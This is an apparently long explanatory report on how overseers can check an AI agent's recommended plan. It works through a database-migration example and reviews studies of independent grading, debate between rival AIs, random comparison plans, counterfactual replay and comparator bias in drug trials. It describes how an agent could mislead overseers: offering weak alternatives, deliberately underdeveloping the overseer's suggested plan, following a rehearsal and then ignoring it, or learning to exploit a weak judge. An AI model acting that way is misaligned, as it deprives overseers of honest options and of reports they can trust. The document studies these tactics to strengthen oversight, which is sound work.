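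In the two-list case, the 15-point difference in approval pushes training towards weak lists. A developer can remove this difference by having the grader compare P with alternatives that the agent didn't supply, and by hiding the agent's own list and explanation from the grader. If P then wins 40 percent of the time whichever list the agent wrote, the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0 = 0, and the agent's choice of list doesn't affect its expected reward.

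Doing this for only part of the training would slow the drift without stopping it. If a tenth of the reward still came from overseers who saw the agent's list, the slope would still be positive, at 0.00375. Williams and colleagues had little success with a different partial remedy, mixing standard safety data into the training. The harmful behaviour persisted even when that data made up as much as 75 percent of the total.

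A slope of zero leaves the agent's existing habits unchanged, so it doesn't teach the agent to write fair lists either. Rewarding lists that look fair could easily backfire, because an agent can satisfy a rule such as "show at least five options" by adding more plans like R.

An agent's private search for alternatives is different from the list it shows the overseer. If the agent writes down possible plans before choosing one, it is more likely to propose S when S is among them, and S would earn a better grade than P. Independent grading can therefore reward a thorough search even though it doesn't reward the displayed list.

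Scoring each plan separately would also keep the agent's list from affecting the grade, but the grades may be less accurate. Rajput and colleagues tested separate scoring with labels, asking Jev a yes-or-no question about each one. Other labels then made almost no difference, but Jev picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often than when it was given all the labels together.

During training, the developer, unlike the overseer of a live database, can also carry out both P and S on copies of the database and measure the time and the losses, at least for tasks that are easy to repeat. But someone still has to think of S. If the independent alternatives were all as weak as R, the agent would gain nothing by slanting its own list, but P would still get a better grade than it deserved.

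## Letting the overseer or a rival AI name the alternatives

An independent grader can catch the agent's omission of S only if someone thinks of S. The overseer might think of it, and can then ask why the agent didn't choose it. A second AI system might too, if it is rewarded for finding a better option than the agent did.

### Asking a planner "why not B?"

Much of the work on such questions concerns automated planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions using an explicit model of what each action does. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) point out that "Why did you do that?" often means "Why didn't you do what I would have done?" To answer, the program follows its original plan up to the point of disagreement, inserts the user's action and replans the rest. It can then show that the user's version fails to reach the goal or is no better than the original.

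Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) made this a repeatable procedure in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. The program turns the user's question into a constraint, adds it to the planning problem, solves the new problem and shows the original and new plans side by side. The user can keep asking questions, each of which adds a constraint, until they accept the explanation or one of the new plans.

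Suppose P moves the database without a rehearsal, while Q and S both include one. The overseer asks, "Why is there no rehearsal?" This question becomes the constraint that the plan must include a rehearsal. The planner returns S because its cost, 8.5, is lower than Q's. The comparison then shows the overseer that S, a plan they didn't know existed, beats P.

The answer also reveals something about the first search. A constraint can only remove plans, so

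lowest cost with the constraint ≥ lowest cost without it

If the plan's cost falls from 13 to 8.5 after the overseer's question, the planner's first plan was not the lowest-cost one. Either its first search was incomplete or it was minimising something other than the overseer's cost.

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) calls an alternative like *rehearsal* a partial foil, because it fits every plan that includes a rehearsal. People seem to find partial foils easier to produce than complete ones. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions, about 90 percent of which contrasted the plan with some alternative. The most common kind, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included a certain action, while 35 questions asked why it used one action instead of another.

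Fox and colleagues warn that a planner may include the user's action in its plan and then undo it. In the database move, the agent could hold a rehearsal, ignore the results and carry out P anyway. That would take five days and still carry a 6 percent risk, for a cost of 14, so P would look better at 13. Forbidding the planner to return to the point of disagreement doesn't fully solve this, because it can rejoin the original plan a few steps later. Fox and colleagues suggest showing the user the costs of both versions and allowing them to insert more than one action.

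The method also relies on the planner's model. Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner agree about the available actions and the starting situation. An agent built on a language model usually has no such formal model. For such an agent, a constraint is just another instruction, and the overseer can't be sure the second search was any more thorough than the first.

### Evidence for and against each option

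In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that the machine should often make no recommendation. Miller describes two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what the right decision is and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Three people chose Bluster when Miller asked an audience of over 100 which friend they would prefer.

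Miller calls Prudence's approach *evaluative AI* and illustrates it with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses, and the doctor picks which to explore. It lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for one type of skin cancer, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. A contrastive explanation gives only reasons for the machine's choice and against the others. An overseer using an evaluative tool could ask for the case against P as easily as the case for it.

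Asking for the case against a favourite may be the most valuable part. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

Two experiments from 2024 tested evaluative AI and reached different results. In *From Evidence to Decision*, 302 people judged whether house prices were low, medium or high, with help from an AI model that was wrong by design on half of the 12 houses.

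| What people saw | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong (%) | Gave a different answer when it was right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's recommendation, with reasons | 74 | 18 |
| The reasons only | 54 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53 | 24 |

People who saw evidence for every price also had the best accuracy scores, which took their confidence into account, and they needed no more time. But for one house the evidence strongly favoured the wrong price, and all the participants chose it.

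The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it is right 90 percent of the time and the rates in the table still hold. Out of 100 decisions, replacing the recommendation with evidence would stop people from following about two wrong answers but lead them to reject about six right ones. That could still be worthwhile if a wrong approval does much more harm than an unnecessary rejection.

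Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no improvement. 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. One group could click to see evidence for and against an above-median income. On average, this group's estimates were the least accurate of the five groups, though the differences could have been chance. Its members took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people who had no AI or only its recommendation. Only 63 percent of them opened the evidence in every round.

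One possible reason for the different results is that people in the house-price experiment saw the evidence without having to ask for it. Neither experiment let people add an option, since one offered three price ranges and the other offered only above or below the median. Both tested whether people weigh a fixed list better, which would help an overseer choose between P and Q but wouldn't add S to the list.

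### Asking overseers before they see the agent's choice

A simpler method is to record the overseer's own choice before showing the AI's recommendation. Yan (2026) tested this in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, with 240 trainee teachers in China. For each of 12 classroom situations, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

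One group answered, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer, while another saw the advice before answering. Half the advice was good and half was misleading. When it was misleading, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that answered first. That would raise a success rate of 40 percent to 56 percent. When the advice was good, the odds were 0.82 times as high in that group. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real reduction.

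If both estimates are right, whether to ask the overseer first depends on how far they can trust the agent. Suppose people who see the advice first are right 40 percent of the time when it is misleading and 80 percent when it is good. Asking them first would then raise their accuracy by 16 points on misleading advice and lower it by about 3 on good advice, so it would raise accuracy overall if more than about one recommendation in six were misleading.

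*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75 percent without AI, 82 percent when they gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and 85 percent when they saw the AI's answers first. The difference between the last two scores was not significant overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answers first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored close to 90 percent, so seeing its answers first was usually an advantage.

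Answering first took the doctors about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after excluding those who hadn't followed the instructions. They didn't seem to mind, and 95 percent said they would use the tool in their daily work. But Miller describes a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before relying on an AI, including asking for their decision first. These designs slightly reduced overreliance, but participants liked them least.

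The trial also revealed a risk in telling the AI what the overseer thinks. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them, and 3 percent of the time when it hadn't. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm in 21 configurations of eight models. On average, the models left out the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points more often when a simulated doctor's reasoning had left it out. GPT-4o's rate of including it fell by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed.

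An overseer who says the choice is between P and Q might therefore make the agent less likely to mention S. The overseer's knowledge is still worth sharing eventually, because the models did much better when the doctor's reasoning included the correct diagnosis. It is safer if the overseer and the agent each record a choice privately before they compare them.

An overseer who has recorded an opinion may still abandon it after seeing the comparison. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that those who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82 percent of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36 percent when they were most confident. The analysts in Anthropic's trial, who knew their methods well, often switched too. Even so, the record lets the company see that the agent changed the overseer's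 mind, and ask why.

### When the overseer has nothing to suggest

Overseers who are asked first can't name S if they have never heard of it. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that users may have no alternative plan in mind, and in an experiment described in the next section, participants rarely named specific alternatives.

Questions about the plan may help such an overseer more than a request for alternatives. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks. Participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, "what if" questions about changing a key step, both kinds or neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although these reduced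 overreliance less.

For the database move, a question about assumptions might reveal that the agent had only considered the company's current contractor. An overseer who knows nothing about S can still say that the company doesn't have to use that contractor. Asking early is probably best, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help human judges once they have seen the output of an AI they know is usually right.

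If the overseer does name an option, the agent may still turn it into a poor plan. Suppose the overseer suggests Q. The agent schedules its steps one after another, though some could run at the same time, and reports 11 days instead of 9. Q's cost rises to 14, and P wins. The agent might have done this because it gets a reward when the overseer approves P, or because it spent hours improving P and only minutes on Q. In either case, its report accurately describes the plan it drew up.

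None of these experiments tested whether agents neglect options that users suggest, but the risk is easy to reduce. A separate system can develop the overseer's option without knowing which plan the agent prefers, and it should get about as much time as the agent spent on P. It could also make its own estimate for P, so that any general optimism or pessimism would affect both plans equally.

### A rival that gains by finding a better plan

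A neutral system works out only the alternatives the overseer suggests, while a rival has a reason to search for new ones. The idea of using a rival comes from debate, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know much less than either decides which is right. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal relies on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

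When this is applied to plans, the agent proposes one and the rival either offers another or declines. The overseer chooses a plan, and the system that proposed it gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. Suppose the overseer judges costs correctly and both systems can find every plan. The rival can beat P, Q, R or doing nothing by offering S, but it can't beat S, so the agent does best to propose S. Comparing P with R no longer helps the agent, because it doesn't control the alternatives.

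A rival could instead earn its reward by exposing a weak foil, pointing out that beating R proves little about P. This is easier than finding S, but it doesn't give the overseer a better option. The rival could also object endlessly, since every list leaves something out. Rewarding it only for naming an omitted option that the overseer prefers would make it focus on omissions that matter.

Developers can use a similar arrangement in training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic argues about a proposed answer before a judge, whose verdict becomes the reward. The paper also describes a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees, debate succeeded most often, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

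### How well people judge debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments on debate and reports mixed results. In 2022, short debates didn't help judges answer questions about a text that they couldn't read in full. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. But another 2024 study found that when debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

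More recent experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Consultancy is closer to an overseer's usual position. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Among people who began with sceptical views, accuracy rose from 62 to 69 percent with debate and from 59 to 64 percent with consultancy, though the difference between the two methods wasn't significant for this group.

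Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

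| What the judges had | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| A debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| A debate, then a group vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The improvements with debate were statistically significant, but individual judges were still wrong 42 percent of the time afterwards. The debate group also started out less accurate than the consultancy group, so its advantage at the end was only about nine points. With roughly a hundred people in each group, a gap of that size could be chance. Voting helped, but discussing the debate with others before giving a final answer made almost no difference.

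Debate helped AI judges less reliably. When the judges weren't told to start with a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent after debate, but Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. A company that replaces a human judge with an AI therefore can't assume that a rival AI will improve the judge's verdicts. These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better.

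In the debates, one of the two answers was always true, whereas in a contest between plans, an agent and its rival could both promote poor ones. The researchers also assigned the answers, so the debaters never had to find an option themselves. The results suggest that a rival can help people judge the options in front of them, but not that it would find S.

### When the rival misses S or the overseer can't judge it

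A rival is most useful if it notices things that the agent misses. Suppose each system overlooks S in 20 percent of cases. Both miss it in only 4 percent if their oversights are independent, but if they are copies of one model that always overlook the same plans, both miss it in 20 percent, so the rival doesn't help. The uninstructed agent's near-identical choices in Anthropic's trial suggest that copies can be very alike. A rival from another developer is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes, though the two may have learned from much of the same text.

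If both systems miss S, the contest can still look convincing. The rival offers Q, the agent defends P, and the overseer reads a detailed argument about whether five days matter more than four points of risk. Neither system has any reason to mention that a better plan might exist.

The other danger is that the rival finds S but the overseer can't tell whether it is better. S costs less than P if 4 + 1.5 × risk is below 13, which means a risk below 6 percent. The rival correctly estimates the risk at 3 percent, but the agent says it is 10 percent. An overseer who splits the difference gets 6.5 percent and keeps P. A rival that expects this may instead suggest a familiar tool that is easier to defend, much like the adviser in Che and colleagues' model.

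Training against such an overseer could make matters worse. Carro and colleagues describe recent work in which debaters trained with a weak AI judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 study, however, models trained through debate did less reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developer wanted) than models given standard training on AI feedback. Theoretical work that Carro and colleagues cite suggests that a varied jury could be harder to exploit, because its members would be less likely to make the same errors.

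A jury still can't settle a disagreement about risk if none of its members know the answer. The overseer could instead ask both systems to name a test that would show which estimate is right, such as a trial move on a copy of the database. Even if the trial took a full day, choosing S afterwards would leave the company three and a half days better off than approving P immediately.

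## Drawing alternatives at random or by a fixed rule

An overseer may never have heard of S, and a rival AI may overlook it or prefer to offer something easier to defend. A random draw or a fixed rule could still put S on the list, because neither depends on anyone thinking S is worth mentioning.

The agent can't tailor a list drawn at random or by a fixed rule to make its plan P look good, provided that someone else draws the list after the agent has committed to P. If the agent could repeat the draw, it would keep whichever list suited it, and if it saw the list before committing, it could propose a plan just good enough to beat the alternatives.

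### How many draws it takes

Suppose a share p of the feasible options beats the agent's choice. One random draw misses all of them with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

probability that at least one of k draws beats the agent's choice = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one plan in twenty is better than P, three draws have only a 14 percent chance of including one. To reach 90 percent, the overseer would need 45 draws, far more than most people will read.

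| Share of options that beat the agent's choice | Chance that three draws reveal one | Draws needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 230 |
| 5% | 14% | 45 |
| 20% | 49% | 11 |
| 50% | 88% | 4 |

The formula counts any plan that beats P, even slightly. If there were 1,000 ways to move the database and the overseer needed to see S in particular, 45 draws would include S less than 5% of the time.

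Random draws give the overseer a fair estimate of how P compares with the other plans. If at least one plan in twenty were better than P, 45 draws would include a better one at least nine times out of ten. An overseer who sees P beat all 45 can therefore be fairly confident that few plans are better. If P has beaten only three randomly drawn plans, the overseer can rule out with the same confidence only that more than 54 percent of plans are better. If the agent picked the 45 plans itself, the overseer would learn almost nothing from seeing P beat them.

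### Why random lists flatter most choices

The main objection to random draws is that most feasible options are poor. In the five-plan example, two of P's four alternatives beat it, so a single draw has an even chance of finding a better plan. But those five plans are already a shortlist. The odds would be lower in the full feasible set, which also includes copying the records by hand, hiring a contractor with no database experience and starting the move on the busiest day of the year.

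If one plan in twenty beats P, about 86 percent of random lists of three alternatives will contain only worse plans. P then ranks first and, under Parducci's theory of ratings, gets the highest possible rating. The overseer may also trust a random list more than one the agent chose, because they know nobody rigged it.

Random lists expose bad choices. A plan ranked in the middle of the feasible set would beat all three random alternatives only about one time in eight. But competent agents seldom propose plans that bad, and the overseer usually has to tell a decent plan from a better one. For that purpose, three random options are little better than R.

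### Where to draw the options from

The usefulness of a draw depends on its source, and each source has a different weakness.

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feasible set | The agent has no influence on the draw | Most options are poor, and nobody can usually list them all |
| The agent's own other attempts | The options are plausible and cheap to produce | The agent tends to repeat itself, and training shapes all its attempts |
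| An independent model | It may think of plans that the agent misses | Different models often have similar ideas |
| Only options above a quality threshold | Few draws go to waste | Whoever scores the options can exclude S |

Drawing from the whole feasible set is practical only when someone can describe that set. In Anthropic's trial with data analysts, four decisions with two options each gave 16 possible analyses, so a program could have listed them all and drawn from the list. A database move has no ready-made set of options, though someone could build a list by combining choices of contractor, copying method, date and rehearsal. The share of plans with a given feature would then depend on how finely that person divided each choice. If the list offers one kind of rehearsal or none, half the plans might include a rehearsal, but if it offers nine kinds or none, nine tenths will.

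The agent's own policy, meaning the range of plans it would produce over repeated runs, is a more convenient source of alternatives. But the uninstructed agent in Anthropic's trial chose the same options in 91 percent of runs. If the database agent were as consistent, ten fresh runs would produce about one plan other than P.

The agent might also learn to write weak alternatives if it knew that an output would be used only for comparison. A developer can prevent this by giving every run the same instructions and choosing at random afterwards which output becomes the proposal. An agent that deliberately wrote a poor plan would then risk having to propose it. The comparison will still leave out any plan that the agent never thinks of.

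Another model may generate the alternatives, but models tend to make similar choices. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), which had AI agents recommend items from lists of 150, reports that using such agents makes people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked 13 models from several companies to find the step at which a failed agent should have acted differently. Pairs of models named the same step 62 percent of the time on average, in runs that averaged 66 steps. Some of this agreement must be due to obvious mistakes in the runs, but an overseer who drew one plan from each of three models could still easily receive the same plan three times.

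A quality threshold can remove many of the poor options before the draw. Suppose a program scores 1,000 plans, of which 50 beat P, and keeps only the top 100. If all 50 better plans survive, half of the remaining options beat P, and three random draws have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the scores are rough and only 20 of the 50 survive, the chance is 49 percent, still much better than the 14 percent without a threshold.

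The forest-fire game used such a threshold. Straitouri and colleagues note that the scores could also come from the numbers a language model computes internally when choosing among possible actions. The scorer should have no stake in P, because a stricter threshold makes the result depend more on the scorer and less on chance.

### Choosing alternatives by rule

A fixed rule can find a good alternative without dozens of draws, but its wording matters. "Always show the safest plan and the fastest plan" would put Q and doing nothing beside P. "Always show the safest plan that takes no longer than the agent's choice" would show S, which is safer than P and just as fast. If the pool contains a plan that is better than P on one measure and no worse on the other, this second rule or its counterpart, "Always show the fastest plan that is no riskier than the agent's choice", will show one.

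The agent can still influence the result if it knows the rule and supplies the estimates. It could make S too slow to qualify by reporting that P takes three and a half days. It could also leave S out of the pool that the rule searches. A fixed rule stops the agent from choosing among alternatives after the search, but the overseer still needs an independent pool and independent estimates.

### One analysis, three or nine

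Showing more alternatives helps only if people use them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each person considered two questions about data: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a capuchin monkey group affects its chance of winning a fight.

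Experts had already written several defensible analyses of each dataset, with results ranging from positive to negative. For one question, each participant saw only the analysis with the lowest or the highest result. For the other, they saw either three analyses (those with the lowest, median and highest results) or all nine. The researchers told participants that an AI had produced the results. Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing them.

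The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (result shown − initial belief)

Someone whose belief moves from 0 to 4 after seeing a result of 10 has a weight of advice of 0.4. Showing several analyses reduced this weight by about 0.28, and the researchers estimated a probability above 99.9 percent that the reduction was real. People's final beliefs were also closer to the median of the nine analyses.

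People spent over two minutes longer on the task when they saw several analyses. On nine-point scales, they rated the task 0.67 points more complex and the presentation 0.41 points more demanding. They also reported slightly more of the kind of effort that helps people learn, though this difference was less certain. Two thirds preferred to see several analyses.

Showing nine analyses instead of three reduced the weight of advice by about another 0.08, but the uncertainty range extended from a reduction of 0.25 to an increase of 0.10. People who saw nine also tended to report a more complex task and less useful effort, with similar uncertainty. The study was too small to find the best number, but it gives little reason to show an overseer nine alternatives when three would cover the range.

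Participants rarely thought of alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked them what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model, and ten more said in general terms that they would change one or the other. One participant wanted to try different approaches but wasn't "sure what exactly those would entail".

The researchers chose which analyses to show, so the experiment doesn't test random sampling. Including the median would naturally draw people towards it. Of the 84 ways to pick three analyses from nine, only one gives the lowest, median and highest results, but 76 include the median or have results on both sides of it. A random draw would therefore usually have shown people that the answer depended on the method, although it would have included both extremes only 8 percent of the time.

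That favourable calculation depends on the experts' work, because all nine analyses were defensible and a random draw couldn't return a foolish one. The single analysis was also always an extreme one, which is when alternatives should help most. The questions, like the decisions in Anthropic's trial, had no right answer. One participant who saw several results chose the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs, and an overseer with a long list of plans could do the same.

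### Random comparisons against chosen ones

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, compared random examples with examples chosen to be informative. Participants corrected the mistakes of an AI agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, the system offered an updated agent, which could be better or worse than the previous one. Most participants decided whether to accept the update.

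The analysis covered 280 people in four groups. One group saw no demonstration and got the update automatically. The other three watched the old and new agents play side by side on a single board. One of these groups saw the board on which they had given their corrections, another saw a random board from a pool of 18, and the last saw the board on which the two agents' scores differed most.

People who saw the board with the biggest difference were the most accurate at judging which agent was better across all 18 boards, and significantly more accurate than those who saw a random board. They also ended up with better agents, which scored an average of 9.77, against 9.02 for the random group and 8.11 for the group without demonstrations.

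The advantage was largest when the update had made the agent worse. People who saw the biggest difference judged 73 percent of those updates correctly, compared with 42 percent for people who saw the board they had already worked on. The new agent often looked better on that board because it had learned from corrections made there. An agent that demonstrates P only on the test it used while writing P could mislead an overseer in the same way.

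People couldn't tell which demonstrations had helped them. Their satisfaction with the three kinds didn't differ significantly, and they thought the familiar board showed most clearly how their feedback had changed the agent. A company therefore probably couldn't find out which comparisons its overseers need by asking which ones they like.

Many random comparisons waste the overseer's attention. Two plans that behave the same way on a random test look equally good, even if one fails badly under heavy load. Someone who can search for a case that reveals the difference should show that case instead.

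But Solomon and colleagues could find the revealing board only because they knew the true scoring rule and could run both agents on every board. In the database move, knowing the true cost of every plan would make the overseer's verdict unnecessary. If the agent did the searching, it could also look for the test on which P beat its rival by the widest margin, a large but misleading contrast. The random boards came from a pool of 18 that the researchers had built to bring out differences, so draws from an unselected pool would probably have done worse.

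The study kept the two agents fixed and varied the situations in which people compared them, so it is more direct evidence about choosing tests than about choosing plans. One sensible compromise would be for a neutral program to search for the tests that most favor P and those that most favor its rival, so that the overseer sees the best case for both.

### Running the alternatives

An overseer doesn't have to judge alternatives by their descriptions if someone can carry them out and measure the results. In counterfactual replay, software restores the situation to what it was before a decision, substitutes a different action and lets events continue.

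Canale and Soulis used this method on agents doing simulated office work for an online retailer, such as paying refunds and correcting stock records. They collected 62 runs in which an agent had reliably failed. A second model read each run and proposed a different action at one step. The software restored the exact state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent finish the job. It did this five times for each proposal.

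The experiment also had a placebo, in which the software restored the same state, repeated the agent's original action and again let the agent continue five times. Agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any help. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 28 percent of the time, so counting those successes as repairs would have given credit to useless advice.

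The best model's proposals raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo. In one example, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email. Several models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five under the placebo. Another model changed the amount of the refund that came before the email, and the agent failed every time, compared with three successes in five with its original action. Both proposals might look reasonable to someone reading them in a list.

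For the database, this means running both P and S several times on copies. Comparing one new run of S with the agent's existing report on P would be less fair, because any difference might come from luck or from starting again.

Replay also addresses the objection that random options are poor. A program could draw 45 plans, run them all and show the overseer only the ones that did better than P. The poor plans would use computing time, but the overseer would never see them, so they couldn't make P look better by comparison. The program would need to repeat the winning runs before showing them, because if a worse plan has a 5 percent chance of beating P by luck, about two out of 45 such plans will appear to win.

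Drawing from several models also becomes more useful. If Canale and Soulis had used the best of the 13 models' proposals for each failure, the agents would have succeeded 72 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the best single model. That comparison is generous, since the best proposals are chosen after the results are known, but a replay system could do much the same. For five of the 62 failures, no model's proposal worked, so pooling models doesn't guarantee a good alternative.

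An overseer usually needs the alternative before the agent acts, and it may be harder to find one then. In a second test, models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on the failing runs was 31 points, down from 45 when it read them afterwards. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear change. A small open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was one of the two best live supervisors, so the system that supplies alternatives may not need to be expensive.

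Replay works only when software can restore the original situation. This is easy for a simulated shop and usually possible for a copy of a database, but nobody can take back a real refund or an email that a customer has read. A copy may also lack the live traffic that causes the real move to fail. And replay covers only the outcomes someone chose to measure, so it could show that S loses less data than P without revealing that S annoys every customer.

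### What drug trials show about comparators

In medicine, interested parties have chosen their own comparisons for decades. In a head-to-head trial, patients receive either the drug being tested or another drug, called the comparator. The maker of the tested drug often pays for the trial and chooses the comparator, the doses and the patients.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined trials of newer drugs for schizophrenia. Two physicians read 30 summaries of company-funded trials, with the drugs' names and doses masked, and judged which drug each summary favoured. They judged that 27 favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid for them.

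One possible reason was the dose of the rival drug. Studies had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects with no extra benefit. Its maker's trials used 2 to 6 milligrams, while some competitors' trials allowed up to 12. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, although 20 was the most effective dose.

These sponsors chose respectable rivals but then put them at a disadvantage, perhaps unintentionally. An agent can do the same to Q by scheduling Q's steps badly. Neither a random draw nor a fixed rule prevents this, because each determines which plan is listed but not how well it is developed.

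Heres and colleagues stress that they can't prove the doses changed any result. They also found that company trials were often better run than independent ones. Their remedies leave the sponsor in charge but limit its discretion. The sponsor could ask the rival company to set the dose of its own drug, or consult outside experts and name them. Regulators could check the plan before the trial begins.

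Later work suggests that the choice of which results to publish may matter more. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials that tested the same combination of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Effexor's maker, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

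Oostrom attributes most of this difference to publication bias, since trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. Differences in dose, trial length and patients didn't explain it, which weakens Heres and colleagues' argument about doses. Sponsors could still have shaped trials in ways that the data didn't record. The difference shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, but other practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

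The equivalent of registration for an agent is to record each intended comparison before it knows the result. If the agent then compares P with S and doesn't report it, the overseer can see the omission. The record doesn't help if the agent never planned that comparison.

Oostrom held the drugs constant, so the 49 percent figure leaves out any advantage from picking a weak rival, and Oostrom finds that companies do pick worse comparators. Sponsors also avoid some comparisons altogether. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (2010) looked at 577 trials involving 15 large companies. Two thirds tested only a single company's products, and just 18 trials with more than one industry sponsor compared rival companies' treatments.

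Other reviews found similar patterns. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (2015) examined 319 trials and found that company-funded trials almost always favoured the sponsor. AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* summarises a review in which trials were over four times as likely to favour a treatment when its maker funded them as when the comparator's maker did, although that figure came from only two papers. MDedge describes an analysis of cancer drugs in which more than half of the head-to-head trials had rules on dose changes or supportive treatment that favoured the new drug.

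### Rules for choosing a comparator

In medicine, the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of research ethics, requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, where one exists. In 2021, China's drug regulator issued guidance suggesting that the comparator in a cancer trial should reflect the best treatment in current practice.

Not all trials comply. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*, checked 453 cancer drug trials in China against treatment guidelines published before each trial received ethical approval. In 60 of them (13 percent), the comparator was not the best recommended treatment, and in 35 of those the guidelines didn't recommend the comparator at all. An earlier study they cite found that 16 of 97 American cancer drug approvals were based on trials with weak comparators.

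It is harder to show that weak comparators changed the results. All 12 published trials with weak comparators succeeded, compared with 84 percent of the other 93, but this difference could be due to chance. When nearly every trial succeeds, a weak comparator can't raise the success rate much, though it can still exaggerate the size of the benefit. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* argues that this probably happened in two prostate cancer trials, which compared new drugs with a placebo even though modestly effective treatments existed. The equivalent in the database example is comparing P with doing nothing.

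The guideline check is a good model for a fixed rule. People with no stake in the trial wrote the standard before the trial began, and others could apply it consistently. Two investigators independently matched trials to guidelines and agreed in 95 percent of cases before any discussion. A company could require agents to compare every proposed database move with the method in the database maker's current manual.

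Written standards go out of date, however. Zhang and colleagues reclassified 24 trials whose comparators had looked weak, because American approvals, American guidelines or later Chinese guidelines supported those comparators. If S relies on a new tool, the manual may not mention that tool. The rule would then compare P with a reasonable alternative but still leave out the better plan.

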